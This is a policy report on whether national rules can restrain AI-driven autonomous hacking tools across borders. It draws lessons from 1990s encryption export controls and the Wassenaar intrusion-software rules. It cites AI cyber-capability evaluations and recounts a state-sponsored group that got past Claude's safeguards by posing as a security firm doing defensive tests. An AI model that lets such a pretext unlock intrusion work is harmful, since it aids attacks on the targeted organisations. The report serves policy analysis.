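# Enforcing national rules on AI hacking capabilities across borders

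## What a national rule needs in order to work on software

An autonomous hacking tool is software in which an AI model plans and carries out the steps of a computer intrusion with little or no human direction. Security staff use these tools for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weak points before criminals do. Criminals and state hackers use the same software without permission. This makes the tools dual-use, meaning they have both lawful and harmful uses.

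Several governments now want to restrict AI hacking tools or set safety standards for the companies whose models power them. Such rules are easier to write than to enforce, because the developer may live abroad, the model may run on a server in a third country, and the software can be copied perfectly for free. How much a national rule can change under those conditions depends partly on how the tools work and partly on fairly old law about borders.

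The tools have improved quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, put seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the average number of steps completed on a fixed computing budget rises from 1.7 for the oldest model to 9.8 for the newest, and the best single run reached 22. Two models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then produced some of the largest jumps the institute had seen, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

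### The parts of a hacking tool

Such a tool has four parts: a model, an agent framework, computing power and network access to the target. The model is a file of learned numbers, called model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. The agent framework is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The framework sends the model a description of the task and the available tools, and the model picks an action, such as running a command that scans a website. The framework runs the command, adds the output to a running record and prompts the model for the next action. This repeats until the attack succeeds or the model stops. According to *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), early systems only suggested next steps to a human operator. Newer ones carry out the whole sequence themselves. *Toward Secure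 AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents* (2026) reports that recent designs add long-term memory and teams of specialised agents.

The framework can be simple. *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of agents on 30 web-hacking exercises with no public solutions. The agents had two tools, one for running commands and one for running short programs. The simplest framework solved 9 exercises with the older model GPT-4.1 and 19 with GPT-5. Adding a planner and an evaluator to check each step left the GPT-5 total at 19, but cut the average cost per exercise from $0.90 to $0.59 and raised the number solved on all three attempts from 12 to 16. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding assistant that Anthropic sells, also solved 19, with only one attempt at each.

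Thirty exercises is a small sample, and all of these models date from 2025. Still, the results point to a problem with banning purpose-built hacking frameworks. Most of the capability comes from the model, so a ban would miss ordinary coding assistants that do the job about as well. It would also apply to the part of the tool that a competent programmer can most easily rewrite.

Computing power also matters, and an operator can buy more of it. AISI measures it in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the budget for an attack from 10 million tokens to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and AISI notes that this took no particular skill from the operator. At advertised prices, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress.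 For network access, Bouchari and colleagues gave their agents only a web address. Anyone can reach a public website from anywhere, so the attacker, the computer running the model and the victim may be in three different countries.

### The forms in which it reaches users

A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and customers use it over the internet. The provider can monitor requests, ban users and withdraw the model, but these controls are imperfect. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against about 30 organisations, in which its model Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the work. According to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, the group got past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing defensive tests.

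The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, run and modify, and permanently loses a host's powers by doing so. Users can remove the safeguards and run private copies that nobody monitors, which is why AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse irreversible.

An agent framework can also circulate by itself as open-source code. Shivam's *ARTEX explained* describes one such framework, ARTEX, which criminals have used since August 2026. It contains no model and connects to whichever one its operator selects. Finally, someone can assemble all the parts and rent the result to other criminals, who then need no technical knowledge. But the seller has to advertise and collect payment, which leaves a trail for investigators to follow.

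One tool can exist in several of these forms at once. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) compares two versions of PentestGPT, a penetration-testing program. The older one used Kimi K2.5, an openly available model, and ran on ordinary university computers. The newer one used Claude through a commercial provider. That provider could have ended the second experiment by closing an account, but no company could have stopped the first.

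### Making rules, judging and enforcing

In law, jurisdiction is a state's authority to set and enforce rules. Ryngaert (2014), in *Jurisdiction*, distinguishes the state's authority to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction), its courts' authority to apply them to cases (adjudicatory jurisdiction), and its officials' authority to compel people to comply (enforcement jurisdiction). A state normally exercises these in that order.

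International law gives states broad power to make rules. A state may legislate for conduct on its own territory and for its own nationals anywhere. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an American summary of the subject, it may also legislate for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home. An attack from overseas on a domestic hospital clearly qualifies. The case is weaker for regulating a foreigner who only publishes a tool that somebody else later uses. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* raises a similar doubt about prosecuting people for web content they never aimed at the country concerned, since nobody can know every criminal law in the world.

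A state can make laws about what people do abroad, but it can enforce them only on its own territory unless another state cooperates. For example, it can make it a crime for a programmer in another country to sell a hacking tool, and a court may hear the case, but its police cannot go there and arrest the programmer.

States with large markets have partly got around this by attaching conditions to doing business inside their borders, which leads foreign companies to change their conduct elsewhere too. The EU did this with its data-protection law, and Ryngaert labels the practice the "Brussels effect". It works on companies that want access to the market. A developer who gives model weights away and earns nothing in the country has less reason to comply, and a criminal has no reason to.

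### The dispute over governing the internet

In the 1990s, it was still debated whether territorial law could work online at all. In *Law And Borders*, Johnson and Post (1996) argued that the internet was breaking the link between physical location and legal power. Messages crossed borders unnoticed and in volumes that no authority could inspect. A determined user could reconfigure a connection to appear to be somewhere else. And if Minnesota could regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans could open it, every other government could regulate every site on the same ground. They wrote that efforts to police the flow at the border were "likely to prove futile", at least for countries that hoped to take part in global commerce. They wanted states to treat cyberspace as a separate place and mostly defer to rules that its users made for themselves.

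Goldsmith published the best-known reply, *Against Cyberanarchy*, two years later. He pointed out that people online affect people in other territories, as they do through telephone calls and cross-border trade, and that states had long regulated the local effects of both. Self-government suits matters that the parties can settle by contract, but not laws that protect outsiders who never agreed to anything.

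On this point, the two sides are closer about hacking than their papers' titles suggest. Johnson and Post limited their deference to rules that do not interfere with the vital interests of outsiders, and a hospital whose records a stranger has stolen is clearly an outsider with a vital interest. So for hacking tools, the question that matters is the practical one of whether enforcement can succeed.

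Goldsmith argues that Tobago can pass a law meant to bind the whole world, but the law reaches only as far as Tobago can enforce it. In general, a state can act against people who are present or have assets on its territory, people against whom a foreign court will enforce its judgment, and people it can get extradited. He thought foreign enforcement and extradition were weak tools across national borders, because courts often refuse to enforce foreign judgments that offend local policy, and extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries.

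Goldsmith argues that a state can still make regulation work through indirect pressure. It can punish local users, put duties on local internet providers and regulate the hardware and software sold at home. These measures make the forbidden thing harder or more expensive to get from abroad. Some people will evade them, but he argues that regulation can be effective without being perfect, as long as these obstacles reduce the activity to a tolerable level.

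Events have mostly supported his view. The Internet Society's *The Internet and extra territorial application of laws* (2018) describes a 2017 US court order that required a broad range of internet providers and search engines to block Sci-Hub, a site offering academic papers. States now routinely assert sovereignty over their networks. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) finds that they disagree mainly about its form, with Russia and China favouring strict national control and Western states a more open network.

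Goldsmith's conclusion does not transfer directly to hacking tools. He used the narrow reach of enforcement to reassure people who feared that every website would face every country's law at once, but that narrow reach is an obstacle for a government trying to stop foreign attackers. His indirect methods also work best where somebody inside the country, such as a gambler or a reader, wants the foreign product, because the state can make it harder or more expensive for that person to get. In an intrusion from abroad, the only local party may be the victim. The government then has to put pressure on an intermediary, a firm that others depend on to reach users, such as a cloud provider or a site that hosts code. This works only if the attacker needs that particular firm.

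### How an export control works

Governments usually try to keep dangerous dual-use products out of foreign hands through export controls, which require a government licence before a listed item or technology goes to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on dual-use items under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* tells exporters to establish five facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do.

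An American company that wants to sell an unpublished program abroad first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, where each entry gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. It then checks a chart with a row for each country and columns for the reasons. An X where the country's row meets a relevant column means that the sale needs a licence, unless one of several standing exceptions applies. Unlisted software falls into a residual class, and the company can skip the chart for it. The company must still check the buyer and the purpose, because the bans on certain end users and end uses cover every item subject to the regulations. Exporters may classify their own products, but they are responsible for mistakes.

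The rules can also apply abroad, when a foreign company resells an American item, builds more than a minimal share of controlled American content into its own product, or makes something directly from American technology. In practice, this broad legal reach depends on an identifiable exporter who knows the customer and has something to lose.

Export controls generally stop applying to a program once it is publicly available as the regulations define it, though some encryption software stays controlled even after publication. A company may therefore need a licence to sell a program to one foreign customer but not to post the same program for the entire world. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far escaped American export restrictions because nobody can contain their distribution after release.

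Hosted models also fit the export control system badly, because the weights usually stay on servers at home and foreign customers can only use them remotely. Whether that use counts as an export became a practical question in June 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models. Part of the uncertainty concerns "deemed exports". The law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Reddie observes that if using a model counts as receiving technology, an export can occur even when the model and the user are both in the United States.

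### Deterrence and substitutes

Two simple formulas help in comparing rules. Both are illustrations, with invented numbers.

The first concerns deterrence. A rule deters a person when

*chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the rule.*

If an attacker expects to make $50,000 and faces a penalty equivalent to $1 million, the rule deters them if the chance of suffering the penalty is above 5%. If the attacker is in a country that does not extradite, that chance might fall to 0.1%. The penalty would then have to exceed $50 million, and raising it that far would not deter someone who could never pay it. Harsher sentences therefore do little where the state cannot reach the offender. The state can reach a company with offices and bank accounts in the country, which is a good reason to aim rules at companies even when criminals cause the harm.

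The second formula concerns supply:

*fall in misuse = share of supply covered × share of affected users who find no substitute.*

If a rule covers 90% of the supply of a tool and 80% of the affected users switch to something else, misuse falls by 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%. Extending the rule to all of the supply would cut misuse by only 20%. Keeping coverage at 90% but reducing the share who switch to 40% would cut it by 54%. In this example, reducing substitution does far more than extending coverage, though coverage is what governments tend to announce.

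The formula treats every substitute as equally good, which is too pessimistic. A user shut out of the best hosted models may have to settle for an open-weight one, and open-weight models gain new capabilities later than the best closed models do. AISI put this capability lag at 4 to 7 months for the open-weight models it tested in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A rule that pushes attackers onto open-weight models gains roughly that much time, but it gains nothing against attackers who have already switched. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports the FBI's finding that attackers running ARTEX mostly chose Chinese models, which were cheap and showed few guardrails.

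### Four questions for any rule

Whom can the state reach? What can it detect? What do users switch to? And what does the rule cost defenders?

The chance of a penalty depends on both reach and detection, and a government may have one without the other. Police may know who wrote a tool but have no means of arresting him. They may also never learn that a resident they could arrest is running an open-weight model on a private computer. The question about switching includes whether a comparable product exists outside the controlling country's reach, which export-control specialists call foreign availability.

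Neither formula accounts for the harm to defenders. Penetration testers need the same capabilities as attackers and type much the same requests, which is how the group that misused Claude could pass for a security company. A filter or licence strict enough to stop such impostors will also stop some real testers. Restrictions can also affect people in other countries. When Bavarian officials threatened to prosecute the online service CompuServe in 1995 over discussion groups that broke German pornography law, Goldsmith recalls, the company had no way to block the groups in Germany alone, so it cut them off for its customers worldwide.

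Defenders have little capacity to absorb such losses. According to Bouchari and colleagues, the world is short nearly 4.8 million security workers, and attackers often begin exploiting a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes. The capability lag gives defenders a head start only if they can use the strongest closed models while it lasts. A six-month wait for a license would use up most or all of that head start.

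## Export controls on encryption: what they stopped and what they did not

In the 1990s the United States used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Like AI hacking tools, it is dual-use and easy to copy. The government enforced these controls for years and then dropped most of them, which makes them a useful test of what such rules can do.

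### Encryption as a weapon

Until late 1996, American law classed most encryption software as a weapon. The State Department's Munitions List, which also covered tanks and body armour, included software with the "capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information", and nobody could export a listed item without the department's licence. The purpose of the controls was to protect American eavesdropping. *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (Richey, 1996), a federal court ruling, quotes the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He argued that the spread of encryption would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to keep vital information from the American government.

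Companies had one way to avoid the munitions rules. The State Department would transfer a mass-market product to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if its encryption met certain criteria, which in practice meant a key of no more than 40 bits. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, therefore offered a weaker version abroad. It used 128-bit keys like the domestic version, but sent 88 of the bits unencrypted, leaving only 40 secret.

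A key of *n* bits can take 2ⁿ values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them one by one. On average, the attacker finds the right key about halfway through. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ values, or about 1.1 trillion, while a 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

In July 1995 the programmer Hal Finney posted a recording of an encrypted Netscape session to a mailing list and challenged readers to decode it. Doligez (1995) announced in *SSL challenge -- broken* that he had decoded it in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers at French research institutes. Another team succeeded at almost the same time. Clayton's *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* lists the public attempts that followed, and the table gives the main ones.

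| Date | Secret key | Machines | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1995 | 40 bits | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | 8 days |
| August 1995 | 40 bits | Computers belonging to about 200 people | 31.8 hours |
| January 1997 | 40 bits | About 250 workstations | 3.5 hours |
| Early 1997 | 48 bits | Up to 5,000 machines at once | 13 days |
| July 1998 | 56 bits | One purpose-built machine | 56 hours |

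Doligez wrote that the export version was supposed to be weak enough for governments to break and strong enough to resist amateurs, but that it failed to resist amateurs. In a mailing list reply, *Re: SSL challenge -- broken* (1995), a reader objected that nobody would tie up 120 workstations to steal one credit card number when there were hundreds of cheaper ways to get one.

That was a fair point in 1995, but it soon stopped being true. *Last nail for US crypto export policy?* (Goldberg, 1997) announced the 3.5-hour break of a 40-bit key. Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, used idle university machines and was slightly lucky to find the key after trying about a third of the possibilities. At his speed of 28 million keys a second, trying every 40-bit key would have taken about 11 hours, and trying every 128-bit key about 4 × 10²³ years.

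The limit on key length was a fixed number, while computers kept getting faster. By early 1997 exporters could get a licence for 56-bit keys if they agreed to key escrow, under which somebody holds a copy of the key for the authorities. The following year, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, broke a 56-bit key.

### How strong encryption got out

Meanwhile, strong encryption was spreading abroad without a licence. Philip Zimmermann, an American software engineer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free e-mail encryption program with no 40-bit limit. In June 1991 somebody posted it to Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups whose servers copied messages to one another. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reports that Zimmermann consistently denied putting it online. The Independent reported that a friend of his had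 posted it.

The authorities investigated anyway. *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (Markoff, 1993) reported that a San Jose grand jury had subpoenaed two publishers selling versions of the program. Prosecutors never charged Zimmermann. In January 1996, when people all over the world could already download PGP, the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the Usenet posting (*US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release*). The prosecutor gave no reason and stressed that the law had not changed, according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*.

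Zimmermann lived in the United States, so the government could have put him on trial. But a conviction would not have removed any copies of PGP from foreign computers, and would at most have discouraged other programmers from releasing similar software.

The rules also did not stop the export of code printed on paper. In early 1994 Philip Karn, an American engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier. The book contained source code, the human-readable text of a program, for several strong encryption methods. The department answered that the book was outside its control. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. In *The Applied Cryptography Case* (2000), Karn mocks this distinction because people abroad could type in the code from the book.

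Officials had a reason to treat the book and the disk differently, because typing or scanning the printed code took time and could introduce errors. Karn conceded that using the book took more effort. But that effort would only hold up someone unwilling to spend a few days typing, and a foreign government could easily pay someone to do it.

Foreign programmers also wrote their own encryption software. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the count in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, this time including American products, and found 865 from 55 countries. Of these, 546 were foreign, with 112 from Germany, 54 from the United Kingdom and 47 from Canada, the three largest foreign sources. About 44% of the foreign products were free, and 34% were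 open source. The survey identified 587 organisations, mostly companies, that sold or gave away encryption, and 374 of them were foreign.

The fall from 805 to 546 foreign products is not good evidence that foreign supply shrank. Both figures are lower bounds, and very few of the 1999 products appear in the later survey. Schneier and colleagues think there are fewer products because the market has become international and almost all software is available online anywhere.

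One comparison of American and foreign encryption products found no difference in advertised strength. It relied on marketing material, which is weaker evidence than a test. However, it also notes that the designs for AES and SHA-3, two American government cryptographic standards, came from outside the United States.

Some products could also move to other countries. The anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, and others continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, which sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland the same year. A government that drives such a project abroad may lose whatever influence it had over the project.

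### The free-speech cases and the retreat

Karn sued over his disk and lost in the trial court. The law barred courts from reviewing what the State Department treated as a munition, so Judge Charles Richey considered only the constitutional claims. He assumed for the sake of argument that the First Amendment's protection of speech covered source code, but found that the government was restricting the disk because of what the software could do, regardless of any ideas it expressed. Such a restriction is lawful if it serves an important interest and limits speech no more than necessary. Karn objected that people abroad could already get the code. Richey treated this as a disagreement with the president's foreign policy, which he refused to second-guess.

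In December 1996, while Karn was appealing, President Clinton moved export control of non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The government no longer officially classed this encryption as a weapon, but the new rules were still strict. Commerce made exceptions for other software that was published or already available from foreign sources, but not for encryption software. Posting encryption code on a website counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it. Printed code remained exempt, although the government reserved the right to restrict pages that people could easily scan into a computer. In *Karn v. U.S. Department of State* (1997), the D.C. Circuit sent the case back to the trial court because of the transfer to Commerce.

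Daniel Bernstein had more success. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he wrote Snuffle, an encryption program whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short code that is hard to reverse, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to export the program, his English instructions and his academic paper. After he sued, the department said that the paper had never needed one.

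In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) ruled for Bernstein, writing for a two-to-one majority of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. She held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get official permission before they speak. She reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. Yet officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the deadline no longer applied if they referred the application to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

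Fletcher emphasised that the ruling was narrow. It did not cover all software, and it left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought exporting source code was more like supplying a tool than speaking. He argued that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt something, and that few could read it.

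The decision never became a lasting precedent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew it later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then changed the rules before the rehearing. Bernstein objected to the new rules too, but in 2003 the trial judge held that he lacked standing, a sufficient personal stake in the dispute to sue.

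Those new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. They loosened the controls on mass-market products and allowed people to publish encryption source code online without a licence, though publishers still had to notify the government. Karn dropped his case, satisfied that he had got nearly everything he wanted. Since 2021, publishers have had to notify the government only if their code uses non-standard cryptography, so most open-source encryption now circulates without any paperwork.

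The last of the three cases produced the clearest statement about speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter that contained such code, but said an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (Martin, 2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. The government must show that the harm is real and that its rule will directly reduce it. National security can outweigh free speech, but the court lacked the evidence to decide whether it did here, and returned the case for reconsideration under the new rules.

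So the government retreated before the courts had settled how much evidence it needed or whether object code had the same protection as source code. Both questions matter for AI. Model weights probably have a weaker claim to protection than source code, because Fletcher relied on the fact that programmers write source code for people to read, and nobody can read weights that way. An agent framework is ordinary source code, so its author would have a stronger case.

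### The weak versions outlived the rule

The weak encryption that companies had built into their products remained after the United States relaxed its export controls in 2000. SSL, which Netscape designed to secure web connections, and its successor TLS let a browser and a server agree on an encryption method that both support. The options included weak export-grade methods, and many servers kept offering them long after the law had changed.

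*A Messy State of the Union*, a 2015 paper by Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, systematically tested popular TLS programs. The work led to an attack called FREAK, which exploits export-grade encryption. The attacker sits between a browser and a server and alters the browser's opening message so that it requests export-grade encryption. The server sends back a weak 512-bit key, which a flawed browser accepts without having asked for it. The attacker works out the matching private key by splitting the large number in the weak key into its two prime factors, and can then read or change the traffic.

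Specialists had thought such an attack was impractical because they believed that almost no servers still offered export-grade methods, and that breaking a separate 512-bit key for every connection would be too much trouble (Green, *Attack of the week*, 2015). But a server often kept the same weak key until someone restarted it, so an attacker could break the key once and reuse the result. In 1999, factoring a number of that size had taken months on about 300 computers and a Cray supercomputer. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) puts the cost by then at about $100. Researchers spent that sum to break a key used by the NSA's website, and were able to insert content into the site.

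*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described a similar attack, Logjam, on a different method of agreeing keys. That method uses public numbers that many servers can share, and 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit set. After a week of preparatory computing on that set, the researchers could break each connection in about a minute, which let them compromise connections to 7% of the million most popular secure websites. *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a set of slides, reports that 10% of popular sites were vulnerable to FREAK, 8% to Logjam, and 25% to DROWN, a third attack on export-era encryption that researchers published in 2016.

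These figures measure how many sites an attacker could have compromised, not how many criminals or intelligence agencies actually used the attacks. Companies that left obsolete code in place for 15 years share some of the blame, but they had written that code to satisfy the export rules. The weakness put Americans at risk along with everyone else.

### What the controls delayed

The failures described so far mostly concern people who made an effort to get strong encryption. Most people used whatever came with their browser, which for many users outside the United States meant 40-bit encryption from 1995 until about 2000. Stronger alternatives existed, including SSLeay, an Australian encryption library. But a secure web connection needs strong encryption at both ends, so a user could not fix the problem alone.

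For an agency trying to read foreign communications, several years of weak encryption in ordinary products could have been very valuable. Richey said in Karn's case that even if some encryption was already available abroad, more would reach foreign intelligence targets without the controls. The 1999 survey does not refute him. Schneier and colleagues report that it showed the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, but a count of products cannot show that. Showing it would require an estimate of how many products there would have been without the controls, and how many people would have used them.

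Schneier and colleagues also provide some support for the opposing case. Their survey responded to proposals for mandatory backdoors, built-in ways for the police to read encrypted data. They argue that smart criminals would switch to foreign products, but acknowledge that the most widely used products are American and that a rule weakening them would mainly affect people who do not care enough about surveillance to switch. Such a rule would be a poor way to catch terrorists, but it would give an agency most of what it needs to read large amounts of ordinary traffic.

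The controls therefore probably kept strong encryption out of ordinary foreign products for some years, but did not keep it from anyone who really wanted it. They also hurt American companies. After Goldberg's result, The Independent's *Security fears give hackers an easy ride in US* observed that nobody would buy American software that a student could crack in three and a half hours. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the intelligence was worth these harms, because the agencies have not published what they gained.

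### What carries over to AI models

The delay worked mainly on people who did not care how strong their encryption was. People looking for a hacking tool compare products and switch when they find a better one, so a government should not expect the same success against them.

Other problems with the encryption controls apply more directly to AI. Punishing a publisher would not recall published model weights, just as it would not have recalled PGP. Hacking tools will also be hard to define. Bernstein built encryption from a component that the rules did not cover, and a ban on hacking tools would have a similar gap for general coding assistants. A fixed technical limit would become outdated, as the 40-bit limit did, though one based on what a model can do would probably last longer than one based on its size.

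The most obvious difference is size. A person could type out Snuffle in an afternoon. At 3,000 parameters (the learned numbers in a model's weights) per page, printing a trillion-parameter model would take more than 300 million pages, so Karn's route of exporting code in a printed book would not work. Size mainly helps a company notice when somebody is stealing its weights. It does little to slow their spread once they are public, because anyone with a fast connection can download a very large file.

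The cost of production is a more useful difference for governments. One student could write strong encryption, and hundreds of organisations outside the United States supplied it. Training a leading AI model requires a lot of computing power and specialist staff, so there are far fewer producers. A government can identify them and set rules for those in its territory before they release anything. This approach fails if even one capable producer elsewhere publishes its model's weights, because anyone can then use the model without paying to train it.

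Foreign encryption also appeared to be about as good as American encryption in the survey, and a 128-bit key was already far too long for anyone to find by brute force. Users who switched to foreign products therefore lost little, whereas attackers who switch to open-weight AI models lose some capability for as long as those models lag behind. Once PGP was online, the encryption controls could not delay determined users even that long.

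That advantage does not extend to the agent framework. Export controls failed to contain PGP, and they are likely to fail with the framework too because it is so easy to rewrite.

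## Export controls on intrusion software and the spyware trade

In 2013, thirteen years after dropping most of its encryption controls, the United States agreed with about 40 other countries to control exports of commercial spyware, which lets a buyer secretly take over a phone or computer and read what is on it. Companies with offices, employees and invoices sell spyware, mainly to governments, whereas PGP was free and had no seller. The spyware controls therefore test what export rules can do when there are companies to regulate.

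### What the 2013 entries cover

The countries acted through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement on exports of arms and dual-use goods. BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) describes a group of 41 states that have kept common control lists since 1996 and revise them every year by consensus. Each member writes the changes into national law and decides licence applications itself, so a company can still export a listed product if its government approves.

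The entries on intrusion software began as a British proposal, according to Export Law Blog. The drafters had in mind products such as FinFisher, which its makers marketed to secret police agencies. Access Now, a digital-rights group, cites products from the Italian company Hacking Team as another example.

The lists define intrusion software as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'" or to defeat a device's protections. It must also either extract or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that the program carries out instructions from outside. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to let an attacker divert it in this way.

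The lists control equipment and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. In a spyware product, the intrusion software is the part that ends up on the victim's phone. The entries apply to the surrounding system that a police agency buys, including the console an officer uses to pick a target, send the infection and read the results.

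The drafters chose this roundabout wording to separate exploits from surveillance products, which take far more time and software to build, according to Just Security. Security researchers routinely write and share exploits, often because a working exploit is the best proof that a flaw is real. Listing intrusion software itself would have required licences for much of that work, and arguably for a traveller who crossed a border with an infected phone. But the entry on know-how undid part of the benefit, because a researcher could send a finished exploit abroad without a licence and then need one to explain how it worked.

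The definition of intrusion software relies on technical abilities so that officials do not have to judge anyone's intentions. Bratus (2015) argued in *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* that this approach cannot work for software. The exemptions partly support his argument. Debuggers, which programmers use to find mistakes, can also divert a program from its normal path, so the drafters had to exempt them by name. They later had to do the same for ordinary software updaters.

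An autonomous hacking tool sold as a product would probably fall under these entries, since it generates and delivers exploits. A general-purpose coding assistant probably would not, because it isn't specially designed to do so.

### How the American rule changed

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence for exporting the new items to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The proposal expressly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software, and unpublished research on software flaws and how to exploit them. BIS said it would look favourably on some buyers, such as the British and Australian governments. It would normally refuse a licence for anything that contained or supported rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence, or zero-day exploits, which use flaws unknown to the software's maker.

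Security researchers and companies protested loudly, as *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019) recounts, and BIS received almost 300 comments. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) sorts the objections into three groups. Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and described the technology wrongly. Many complained that companies would need licences for large numbers of harmless transactions. Many warned that the control on know-how could cripple research. The deemed-export rule would have made this last problem worse, because an American company might have needed a licence before one of its foreign engineers could discuss an exploit in a Texas office.

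The US government dropped the proposal and returned to Wassenaar to renegotiate the entries. In December 2017 the members agreed to three changes. They replaced the vague wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", which better describes how an attacker directs a compromised machine. They exempted know-how exchanged for cyber incident response or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those who can fix it. They also exempted products that only provide basic updates.

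BIS issued its new rule in October 2021. It took effect on 7 March 2022, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*, more than eight years after the original agreement. KPMG's *U.S. final rule, information security controls of cybersecurity items* (2022) reports that a final version followed in May 2022, with adjustments in response to comments.

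The main addition was a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters ship to most countries without applying for a licence. It does not cover embargoed countries such as Iran. With some exemptions, it also excludes government buyers in a long list of countries, including China and Israel, and private buyers in a shorter list, including China and Russia. Exporters cannot use it if they know, or have reason to know, that somebody will use the item on a computer system without the owner's permission.

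BIS expected the rule to have little effect on business, based on shipments in 2020. Companies made 980 that year under the existing list entries that the rule amended, and only 120 of them, worth $1.9 million, went to countries where the exporter would now need a licence. But BIS had no such data for the new intrusion-software entries, which were the ones researchers worried about. The law firm DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argues that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each transaction that it will help with only a narrow subset of exports. Researchers working alone often cannot afford a lawyer to work through those facts, as a large company can.

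### Does a researcher need a licence to send an exploit abroad?

Suppose a researcher in the United States finds a flaw in a router made by a German company. She writes a working exploit and sends it to the company, with an explanation of how it works, so the company can fix the flaw.

She does not need a licence. The exploit is intrusion software, which the list does not control by itself. The list does control know-how for developing intrusion software, which includes her explanation, but the explanation is exempt as vulnerability disclosure. The exemption applies whoever the recipient is, so she could send the same material to a router maker in China, though she would still have to check that the company was not on an American blacklist.

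Now suppose she sends a complete attack tool, which delivers the exploit and then controls the router. The list covers the tool, and the disclosure exemption applies only to know-how, so she has to rely on ACE instead. ACE lets her send the tool without a licence to the German company, and to a private Chinese company if she is sending it so that the company can fix the flaw. She would need a licence to send it to a Chinese government agency, even for that purpose.

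Exploit brokers buy flaws and resell them, usually to governments, so explaining a flaw to a broker does not count as disclosure. A researcher would need a licence to sell the exploit to a private broker in Russia, but could sell it to one in Germany under ACE unless the researcher had reason to know that somebody would use it to break into computers. That is hard to rule out when a broker does not name its customers.

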